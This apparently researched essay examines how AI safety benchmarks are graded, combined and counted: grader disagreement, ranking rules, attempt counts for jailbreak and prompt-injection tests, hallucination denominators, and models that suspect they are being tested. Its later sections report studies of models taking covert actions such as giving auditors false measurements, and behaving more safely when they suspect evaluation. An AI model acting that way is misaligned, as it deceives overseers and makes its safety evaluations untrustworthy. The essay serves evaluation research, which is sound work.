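Shaik and colleagues suggest adjusting the average score by multiplying it by the share of clear answers. This corrects the advantage that unclear answers give a model, but it can overcorrect. A model that produced only gibberish would score 0, the same as one that complied with every harmful request. Danube3.1 gave far more harmful answers than OPT-125M, but after the adjustment it ranks higher, with a score of 0.23 compared to 0.11. They also recommend reporting the share of unclear answers separately, which is better because readers can then apply any of these rules.

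A second grader doesn't resolve the problem either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave the same label to 75% of the HarmBench answers. They directly contradicted each other on only 4%, where one chose "safe" and the other "harmful". On the remaining 21%, one chose "unclear" and the other didn't.

More precise instructions might help, but grader models don't always follow them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a benchmark that gave graders modified definitions of safety. The graders changed 5% of their labels on average, but applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15%. In Reynolds's own pilot of only 54 answers, no grader setup identified more than two of the eleven partial successes. People may therefore need to read at least a sample of the unclear answers.

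### Five benchmarks with interchangeable parts

A benchmark has two main parts, a set of requests and a way of grading the answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI providers' usage policies, paired each benchmark's requests with each benchmark's grader, and tested the 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. Each model answered each request once, and all five graders scored that same answer. Only the comparisons between graders therefore reanalyze the same data, since each set of requests needed its own answers.

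The graders had very different standards. On the ForbiddenQuestions requests, the benchmark's own grader labelled 97% of answers unsafe, apparently because it flagged almost anything that looked like an answer. The other four graders labelled roughly 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe, with the lowest figure coming from JailbreakBench's grader, which requires specific harmful details.

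Changing the grader also seemed to affect a model's unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The typical spread (the median standard deviation) was 15.5 points across graders and 9.9 points across sets of requests. But the spread was larger across graders for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference (P = 0.05) suggestive.

The rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions grader because it barely distinguished between models. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, especially those fine-tuned for finance or medicine. WiroAI-Finance, for example, moved across a range of nine places depending on the combination.

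Agreement also depended on the type of harm. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models on each harm separately, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. In many of the disputed cases, a model had explained a harmful practice, such as how data breaches can expose private information, without giving instructions for it. Some graders penalised any substantial explanation, and others penalised only actionable steps. A claim that one model is safer than another on privacy therefore needs a definition of a privacy failure, even if the benchmarks broadly agree on other harms.

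### Four tests of AI agents

The five benchmarks in that study all test whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared benchmarks that test for different dangers. They evaluated twelve models acting as agents on four benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm** tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for a user (50 tasks).
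- **AgentDojo** tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as emails, an attack known as *prompt injection* (50 cases in each of five simulated workplaces).
- **InjecAgent** also tests for prompt injection (50 cases).
- **ODCV-Bench** tests whether an agent breaks rules in order to meet a performance target (40 scenarios in two versions).

The results for four of the models show how much the rankings differ. Higher scores are less safe:

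| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% | 29.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% | 45.8% | 74% |

Grok had the worst score of any model on both AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but the best on AgentDojo. Opus had the best score on ODCV-Bench and tied for the worst on AgentDojo.

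Li and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure overall agreement among the rankings, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (P = 0.94). Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there is no sign of agreement.

The rankings disagree partly because some tests couldn't separate the models. Ten of the 11 models scored 0% on InjecAgent and Grok failed one of 50 cases, so that benchmark produced hardly any ranking. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 4% and 20%, and with only 50 tasks each, their confidence intervals all overlap. The low W shows that these four sets of results don't support one overall ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying dangers are unrelated.

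The AgentDojo results also need checking. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all obeyed the hidden instructions 100% of the time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test for prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% figures to highly capable agents following every instruction they find. They point out that models rank similarly across four of AgentDojo's five workplaces, with taus of 0.76 to 0.92, so the ranking is unlikely to be noise.

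But similar rankings across workplaces wouldn't reveal a reversed scale. Li and colleagues calculate the attack rate as 1 minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would reverse the whole column. Nothing they report shows that this happened, but if it did, correcting the column would give a W of about 0.45 and move Opus from fourth place to first by average score. Reading a few dozen of the recorded runs would show whether the column is reversed.

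### Average, worst case or number of wins

Even with accurate scores, an analyst needs a rule for combining scores from several benchmarks into one ranking. Suppose Model F has unsafe rates of 2%, 30% and 10% on three benchmarks, and Model G has 12% on each.

| Rule | Model F | Model G | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate | 14% | 12% | G |
| Worst unsafe rate | 30% | 12% | G |
| Benchmarks won | 2 | 1 | F |

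The average suits someone who expects all three kinds of request about equally often and considers the failures equally bad. The worst case suits someone who thinks an attacker will look for the model's weakest point. Counting wins ignores the size of the gaps, which helps if a 10-point difference on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as a 10-point difference on another. But it gives Model F's 18-point deficit on the second benchmark the same weight as its 2-point lead on the third.

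AIR-Bench, a Stanford benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, gives a real example. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for four groups of risks, where 1 is the safest possible score. GPT-5 had a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.93 to 0.90), and its lowest score was slightly higher too (0.83 to 0.81). But Claude scored higher on content safety and societal risks, and the two tied on legal risks. GPT-5 led only on system and operational risks, by a large enough margin (0.98 to 0.81) to give it the higher average.

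In Li and colleagues' results, Opus is safer than Grok by average and by benchmarks won (three of the four), but Grok is safer by worst case. All three rules favour Qwen 3.5 Plus over the other models with complete results. It has the lowest average, ties for the lowest worst-case score, and wins at least as many benchmarks as it loses against each other model. So the rules can agree on a winner even when the benchmarks don't, though this result assumes that a lower AgentDojo score means a safer model, as on the other benchmarks.

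Published safety rankings often use the average. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, averages scores from six tests of high-risk behaviour for its dashboard's Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. An average is easy to understand, and a model's average doesn't change when someone adds another model to the table. But averaging counts a point on one test as worth the same as a point on any other.

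Rules that use only rankings avoid this assumption but can fail to produce an overall order. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Arrow*, where they ranked models by accuracy, speed and brevity on a benchmark of general knowledge. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so counting wins can't rank them. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

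Averaging the models' ranks removes the cycles, but then the order of two models can depend on whether a third is included. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, the least accurate model in the comparison. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged, which put GPT-3.5 ahead overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

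No rule of this kind can avoid every such problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall order for every possible set of rankings.
- If every ranking puts one option above another, so does the overall order.
- No single ranking always determines the result.
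- The order of two options depends only on how the rankings order those two.

The proof covers every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only sets that can be combined consistently. If the models can be placed along a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance in either direction, counting wins gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found that this held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested.

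Some ranking rules are harder to game than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top. On a reasoning benchmark with 24 tasks, the typical model needed 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores and 22 if it used the *mean win rate*, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks. This is probably because a huge lead on one task can raise an average score a lot, while a win rate can't go above 100%. When the ranking counted tasks won in head-to-head comparisons, the typical model needed only 12.

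### When a ranking can be trusted

The best evidence that rankings change little when the grading rule changes comes from *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pairs images with harmful questions in Korean. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, graded the answers of 12 models, including GPT-5 nano itself. The paper compares four rules: using each grader alone, calling an answer unsafe if at least one grader does, and calling it unsafe only if both do. On questions about specifically Korean topics, the average unsafe rate ranged from 13.8% when both graders had to call an answer unsafe to 30.9% when one was enough. The order of the models changed little. Kendall's tau between the main ranking and each of the other three was between 0.79 and 0.85, which means that at most about 7 of the 66 pairs of models changed places.

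Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule affects the rates but not the order is too strong for their second set of questions, which covers general risks. One alternative rule gave almost the same order as the main one (a tau of 0.94), but the other two gave a tau of only 0.52, which means about 16 of the 66 pairs of models changed places. Eight of the 12 models had unsafe rates between 35% and 45% on this set, so a small change in grading can reorder them. The most and least vulnerable models stayed the same under all four rules on both sets.

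Models at the extremes also kept their places in the HarmBench study and in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's, but both studies included models that were far apart. On HarmBench, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was at least 13.3% under every version of the instructions, while MiniMax M2's never rose above 4.2%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 models included some modified to stop refusing, and almost any grader can tell models like these from much safer ones. A buyer is more likely to be choosing between two mainstream models with similar scores, and should compare the gap between those scores with how much it changes from one reasonable grader to another. A 5-point lead that stays between 3 and 7 points is more trustworthy than a 10-point lead that reverses under one grader in four. The buyer should also count every unclear answer against the leading model and in favour of its rival. If the leader is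 still ahead, nobody needs to resolve those answers.

An extreme score on one benchmark doesn't determine a model's overall rank when the benchmarks test for different dangers, as Grok's results show. One model ranks above another under any sensible rule only if it does at least as well on every benchmark and better on at least one. In Li and colleagues' results, Opus meets this condition against Gemini 3.1 Pro because it is safer on ODCV-Bench and tied on the other three. On the published scores, only 9 of the 55 pairs of models have a winner by this standard. The order within each of the other 46 pairs depends on how much weight someone gives to each kind of failure.

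## Counting attempts and choosing denominators

Even when graders agree on every run, someone has to decide how many attempts a model gets at each item and what to divide the count by. In 2025, Google DeepMind changed a score from about 0.15 to 0.73 by counting attempts differently, apparently without rerunning the model.

### A score that rose from 0.15 to 0.73

The score came from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that would each take a human practitioner several hours. Google DeepMind used five of them, because the other two need internet access. In one problem, the model has to speed up a training script without changing the resulting model. A score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means matching a good solution written by a person.

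The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, had no RE-Bench score, so the 0.15 must have appeared in a version between then and 9 May. In the 9 May version, Google gave the score as 0.73 and said it had recalculated the result "using METR's methodology".

Google probably rescored the same RE-Bench runs, though it didn't say so. The new score is for the same March model, and Google did not run RE-Bench on the newer May model. Google said it updated the results of its tests of deceptive behaviour "based on new versions of the evaluations", which suggests it reran those tests, but it didn't use that wording for RE-Bench.

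METR's method gives the model a total time budget and lets it keep its best result. By June 2025, Google DeepMind had described the calculation in detail. It made 64 runs of 45 minutes each, drew 43 of them at random (about 32 hours of work), took the best score, and repeated the draw many times. On one problem it used the average score instead, because the model can't see its own score there and so couldn't pick out its best run.

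An average of 0.15 and a best score of 0.73 can come from the same runs. If one run in five scored 0.73 and the rest scored 0, the average would be about 0.15, and the best of 43 runs would almost always be 0.73.

The average is what someone can expect from one run. The best of 43 is what a laboratory gets if it can afford 43 runs and can tell which one worked. That is closer to how people would use a model for this kind of research, but it favors the model in a comparison with people, because METR designed the problems around eight hours of expert work.

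Google's conclusion stayed the same when the score changed. The 9 May version still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average, and Google still cited its poor median performance as a reason to think it couldn't speed up AI research much. Both figures can be right, but each alone gives a very different impression of the model. In June, when the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, Google DeepMind gave another reason for its conclusion. It had set its alert threshold above human performance, without giving the value, because it expected short, self-contained problems to be especially easy for AI.

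### At least once, or every time

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance that another succeeds. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that all *k* succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

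As the number of attempts grows, the chance of succeeding at least once quickly diverges from the chance of succeeding every time. An agent that finishes a task in half its attempts has a 99.9% chance of finishing it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 0.1% chance of finishing it all ten times.

An evaluator can often estimate the first figure from stored runs. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the chance that a random draw of *k* runs includes at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With two successes in ten runs, the chance for a draw of five is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. But *k* can't exceed *n*, and the estimate is poor when *n* is small. The blog post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* criticises Anthropic for using only four runs on one AI research task, even though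 the results varied a lot from run to run.

In the same post, the author objects to Anthropic's use of a single attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. Anthropic had earlier planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because a developer could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The author agrees with that reasoning but concedes that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task would score 10% with one attempt per task and about 65% with ten, so even the more cautious rule would miss about a third of the tasks Anthropic wanted it to catch.

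Comparisons between models become unreliable when the models get different numbers of attempts. In its hacking tests, Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. On one set of challenges, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts per challenge and older models 10 to 30. Suppose two equally capable models each solve a challenge in 3% of attempts. A model given 20 attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once, while a model given 40 has a 70% chance. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement over the older models could therefore come from the extra attempts.

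Developers also compare models' general abilities using scores that count attempts differently. In its April model card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem. For xAI's Grok 3, Google listed and labelled two scores, 77.3% with one attempt and 93.3% from taking the most common of 64 answers. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the difference in method put Google's own model at a disadvantage. Its score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from one attempt, while the results Google took from the website MathArena used the best of 32.

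### From one attempt to a hundred

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on safeguards, where a success means the model failed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports how often models' safeguards break when someone tries to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Its headline figure is the chance of a break within one attempt. The table gives that figure for chemical weapons and shows what the chance of at least one break would be over more attempts if the attempts were independent.

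| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

On one attempt, Neon's break rate is four times Astra's. Over 100 attempts it would be only a third higher, because neither rate can go above 100%. A company choosing between the two could reasonably judge the difference to be large or small, depending on how many attempts it counts.

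The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would be 6.7%, which sounds much less worrying.

### Requests that always break

Extra attempts can change which model is safer when the chance of success varies by request, since a model may consistently refuse one request and comply with another every time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every request, the ranking would never change, because a higher success probability *p* gives a higher break rate at every number of attempts *k*.

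Suppose Model H has a 2% chance of breaking on each attempt at any request, while Model J always breaks on 5% of requests and never on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Share of requests broken, Model H | Share of requests broken, Model J | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | H |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | H |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | J |
| 20 | 33% | 5% | J |
| 100 | 87% | 5% | J |

Model H is safer for the first two attempts, and Model J is safer from the third onwards. The evaluator has to repeat the same requests to find this, because a one-attempt test can't reveal it, however many requests it includes.

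Real models probably fall between H and J. When some requests are easier to break than others, the formula for independent attempts overstates the share that will break, because many of the extra attempts go to requests that have already broken or never will. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of chemical requests that would break within 100 attempts could be from 1.4%, if it behaves like Model J, to 76%, if it behaves like Model H. The share could also exceed 76%, since an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts than on the first.

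A model may also score zero on a test that it can sometimes pass. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of 11 tests of situational awareness, which check whether a model understands and can change the system it runs in. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would still score zero in 50 independent trials about once in 20. Over 100 more trials, that model would almost certainly succeed at least once. Google counted two of the 11 tests as solved. The model must have succeeded at least once on three, so the rule from the hacking tests, where one success was enough, would have counted three as solved.

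### Attempts, messages and people

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. The contest of November 2026 shows how much the denominator matters:

| Count | Total | With a break | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |
| People | 4,508 | 1,179 | 26% |

A developer could write that 97% of attempts failed, and a critic that one person in four succeeded. Both are correct.

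The two rates together also suggest that some attempts were likelier to succeed than others. The average participant made about 1,260 attempts. If everyone had made that many, each with an independent 2.8% chance of a break, practically everyone would have succeeded. But 74% of participants never did, which is what independent attempts would produce if each person had made only about 11. Many people probably gave up early, and those who kept going were probably more skilled. The 1,179 successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% rate is therefore a poor guide to the chances of either a casual user or an expert.

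Break rates also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall 2.8% is a pooled rate, so it would fall if contestants spent less time on the weakest models.

An "attempt" can mean a single message or a whole conversation. The contest counts each message from a participant as an attempt. If a model refuses nine messages in a conversation and complies with the tenth, its break rate is 10% per message but 100% per conversation. Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks include attacks that run over several messages, so their one-attempt rates aren't directly comparable with the contest's.

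### Matching the count to the threat

For accidental harm to ordinary users, the one-attempt rate is usually the most useful, as long as the test requests resemble real ones. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures.

A determined attacker can keep trying for one particular answer, so the chance of at least one break in *k* attempts is more relevant. The evaluator should set *k* to the number of attempts the attacker could make before running out of money or losing the account. If the developer closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, 100 attempts may be unrealistic for one person but easy for a group with many accounts.

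This count assumes that the attacker recognises a good answer. Someone who asks for malicious code can run it to see whether it works, but a novice who asks for a biological procedure may not know the right answer from a plausible wrong one. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many novices used the wrong materials even though no model was trying to mislead them. For a novice like this, one correct answer among 20 is worth much less than the formula implies.

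Some plans require answers to several different requests. With 20 attempts at each of five requests, an attacker using Model H would have a 33% chance of breaking any given request but only a 0.4% chance of breaking all five. With Model J, the attacker would succeed only if all five requests were among those that always break, and more attempts wouldn't help.

If attackers share what they find, whether anyone succeeds matters more than how many people do, because others could use one successful contestant's method. The developer should then count how many dangerous requests at least one person has gotten the model to answer, rather than rely on the 2.8% or the 26%.

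For an agent that works without supervision, the relevant figure is often the chance that every attempt succeeds. An agent that handles 99% of payments correctly has only a 37% chance of handling 100 independent payments without a mistake.

An evaluator can also focus on the worst attempts without letting a single one decide the result. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's main measure of resistance to attacks was the average score on the most harmful 10% of attempts. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts produce a fully harmful answer and the other 98 a harmless one. The average safety score is 98% over all attempts but 80% over the worst ten. Both averages come from the same graded answers, but the second gives more weight to rare failures.

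### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Denominators cause similar problems in tests of factual accuracy, where a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Many readers would take the rate to mean the share of answers that are false.

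Suppose two models each get 100 questions:

| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 |
| Declined | 8 | 42 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 18% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |

Model X has twice Model Y's hallucination rate, but it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Someone with these questions is better off asking Model X, however bad a wrong answer would be.

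The hallucination rate is a narrower measure. It counts only the questions a model doesn't get right, and measures how often the model guesses on them instead of admitting that it doesn't know. This is worth measuring, especially for people whose questions are harder than the ones in the test. Suppose that on harder questions X's accuracy falls to 30% and Y's to 10%, and their hallucination rates stay the same. X would then give 42 wrong answers per 100 questions and Y would give 27.

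But a model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned more. If Y learned the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it would have 70 right answers, 18 wrong and 12 declined. Its hallucination rate would double from 30% to 60%, although it gave no more wrong answers.

X's and Y's rates are also hard to compare because they cover different questions. X's rate is based on the 20 questions it didn't get right, and Y's on 60. If X missed only the hardest questions, or those with a tempting wrong answer, it might guess no more often than Y does on those questions. An analyst with the full records could check this by comparing the models only on questions that neither answered correctly.

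Readers who know a model's accuracy *a* can convert its published hallucination rate *h* into the share of all questions it answers wrongly, which is *h* × (1 − *a*). A hallucination rate of 60% means 12 wrong answers per 100 questions at 80% accuracy, but 36 at 40% accuracy. Readers therefore can't determine from the hallucination rate alone which model will give them fewer false answers.

### Refusals against errors

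Model X gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model Y, so seeing the counts ends the dispute over which is better. In the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, models with fewer failures of one kind had more of another, and no one could tell from the counts alone which was better.

Technology Magazine reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions in some tests without web search. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. One reader could call the Claude models safer because they gave fewer wrong answers, and another could call them less useful because they so often declined.

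In an invented example, two models are each asked 100 questions. The bold model gets 55 right and 40 wrong and declines 5. The cautious model gets 25 right and 5 wrong and declines 70. The cautious model has the lower error rate whether its wrong answers are divided by all questions, by answers given or by questions not answered correctly, so the choice among these denominators doesn't change which model ranks better on errors.

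Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the bold model scores 55 − 40*c* and the cautious one 25 − 5*c*. They tie when *c* is 6/7, or about 0.86. Someone brainstorming quiz questions, who will check the answers anyway, might put *c* well below that and choose the bold model. Someone looking up a drug dose should put it far higher. A benchmark that subtracts one point for each wrong answer sets *c* at 1 for every reader, which would narrowly favour the cautious model here.

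Models can also decline questions for different reasons. In an example from Technology Magazine, Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to say where a YouTuber got married, while Opus 4 answered correctly. Sonnet's refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer, so it isn't evidence that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. If 10 of Model Y's 42 refusals were of this kind, excluding them from the denominator would raise its hallucination rate from 30% to 36%.

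## Runs in which the model suspects a test

An evaluator may also have to decide whether to count some runs at all. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning mentions that the request or scenario looks like a test. Researchers call this *verbalised evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an evaluation will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. The evaluator can pool the runs with such remarks with the rest, drop them, or report the two groups separately.

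### A failure rate that nearly halves

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an old model and a new one once on each of the same 1,000 scenarios and counts the failures.

| Runs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 4 of 400 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Others | 48 of 600 (8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

The overall failure rate has nearly halved, even though the new model fails as often as the old one when it suspects a test and more often when it doesn't. The rate fell because the new model suspects a test twice as often and such runs rarely fail, which is the mechanism behind Simpson's paradox. If the new model had suspected a test in only 40% of its runs, like the old one, with its failure rate in each group unchanged, its overall failure rate would have been 6.4%.

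The developer could truthfully report the overall fall from 5.2% to 2.8%, and a critic could truthfully report the rise from 8% to 10% in runs where the model did not suspect a test. The critic's figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but they are less precise because the new model has only 200 such runs. The 95% confidence interval is −2.7 to 6.7 percentage points for the rise and 0.7 to 4.1 points for the overall fall. The critic can say that the improvement disappears when the runs are split by whether the model suspected a test, but not that the new model has become worse.

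Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, and that it voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models. These findings don't show whether the suspicion caused the improvement. To find out, a reader needs separate results for runs in which the model voiced suspicion and runs in which it didn't.

### Why dropping the suspicious runs is not enough

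Dropping the runs in which the model suspects a test would leave rates of 8% for the old model, over 600 scenarios, and 10% for the new model, over 200. The comparison could still be unfair, because the 200 scenarios may be harder.

Suppose the old model was also unsuspecting in all 200 of those scenarios. The table is consistent with it having failed in 30 of them, in which case the failure rate fell from 15% to 10% with the new model, or in only 10, in which case the rate rose from 5% to 10%. An analyst with the full records can find out which happened by comparing the models only on scenarios where neither suspected a test.

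Even that comparison leaves out the scenarios that made either model suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a survey of open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, found that suspicion depends on how plausible the task is. Scenarios with extreme stakes are often the least plausible, so dropping runs in which the model is suspicious may exclude the dangers that the evaluator most wanted to test.

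A prompt's format can also affect whether a model suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on one set of prompts but 0.508 on a second, in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and test requests could look casual. Gemma had apparently recognised the format of benchmarks, which may have little to do with how dangerous a request is.

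Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 took fewer covert actions, such as giving an auditor false measurements, in runs where it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo first took this as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it suspected a test, but withdrew that conclusion because the correlation came from differences between test environments. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a second analysis, which used better graders and, in one environment, a stricter definition of deception. Across 3,110 runs, the correlation was tiny but still statistically significant (−0.051, P = 0.004). Within most environments, Apollo found no significant relationship.

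In one environment the relationship was reversed, and covert actions were more common in runs where the model suspected a test. Apollo attributes this to GPT-5 reasoning much more deeply about the ethical conflict in the runs where it went on to act covertly. Suspicion can therefore be a by-product of long deliberation. Dropping the runs where the model suspected a test in that environment would have removed a disproportionate share of the failures.

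The result also depends on how suspicion is defined. In 48% of runs, GPT-5 showed broad awareness, meaning it reasoned about how the environment would be graded or what it rewarded. In 14.4%, it showed narrow awareness, reasoning specifically that someone was testing its alignment or ethics. Among runs with covert actions, 72.4% showed broad awareness and 7.2% showed narrow awareness. Over all environments, covert actions were almost three times as common in runs with broad awareness as in runs without it, but less than half as common in runs with narrow awareness as in runs without it. Excluding runs with broad awareness would therefore lower GPT-5's rate of covert actions, while excluding runs with narrow awareness would raise it.

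A model can also suspect a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated suspicion in most of the models it surveyed, which could mean that they suspected nothing or that they didn't mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The gap in type hint use between test and deployment was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in a smaller one. Because they trained the models to show this gap, the result shows only that it can remain when the reasoning doesn't mention a test, not how often that happens in ordinary models.

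Anthropic left most results from a test of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, and cited unvoiced suspicion as a reason (quoted in Willison, 2025). The test used variants of three basic scenarios, and the model had voiced suspicion in all three. Anthropic expected it to be suspicious in the remaining runs too, even when it didn't say so. This was a reasonable argument against treating good behaviour there as reassuring, but any failures would still have been of interest because they would have occurred despite the suspicion.

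### Different kinds of suspicion

Separating these runs from the rest matters most if suspicion changes what a model does. In their 2026 post *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety*, Aranguri and Bloom argued that it does. They reported that when Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, wrote that it suspected a test, that sentence itself changed how often the model complied with requests.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. They took the 55 harmful requests in the FORTRESS safety benchmark that aroused the most suspicion, and ran each 500 times on another open model, Qwen3-32B. A grader model sorted the runs by what Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned. Refusing is the safe response to every request.

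| Mentioned in the reasoning | Runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Tests of both capabilities and safety | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |

Here, the model suspects a capability test when it thinks the user is checking what it can do, such as follow complicated instructions, and a safety test when it thinks the user is checking what it will refuse to do.

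The refusal rate over all runs was 44.7%. Dropping every run in which the model suspected a test lowers the rate to 34.7%, while dropping only the runs in which it mentioned a safety test lowers it to about 38%. Two evaluators who both say they "removed evaluation awareness" could therefore publish different rates from the same records.

In the pooled counts, runs that mention a safety test have a refusal rate 45 percentage points higher than runs that mention no test. The gap falls to 35 points when each request counts equally, so part of it comes from differences in the requests. The remaining gap is still large, but it doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the refusals, because both could result from the same line of reasoning.

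To test whether suspecting a test changes how often Qwen refuses, Zhuang and Aranguri took one unsuspicious run for each of 52 requests, inserted a sentence into the reasoning, and had Qwen continue from there 50 times. The sentence said that the user might be testing Qwen. Qwen refused 58.7% of the time when the sentence didn't specify what was being tested, 48.8% when it specified the ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% when it specified the ability to refuse.

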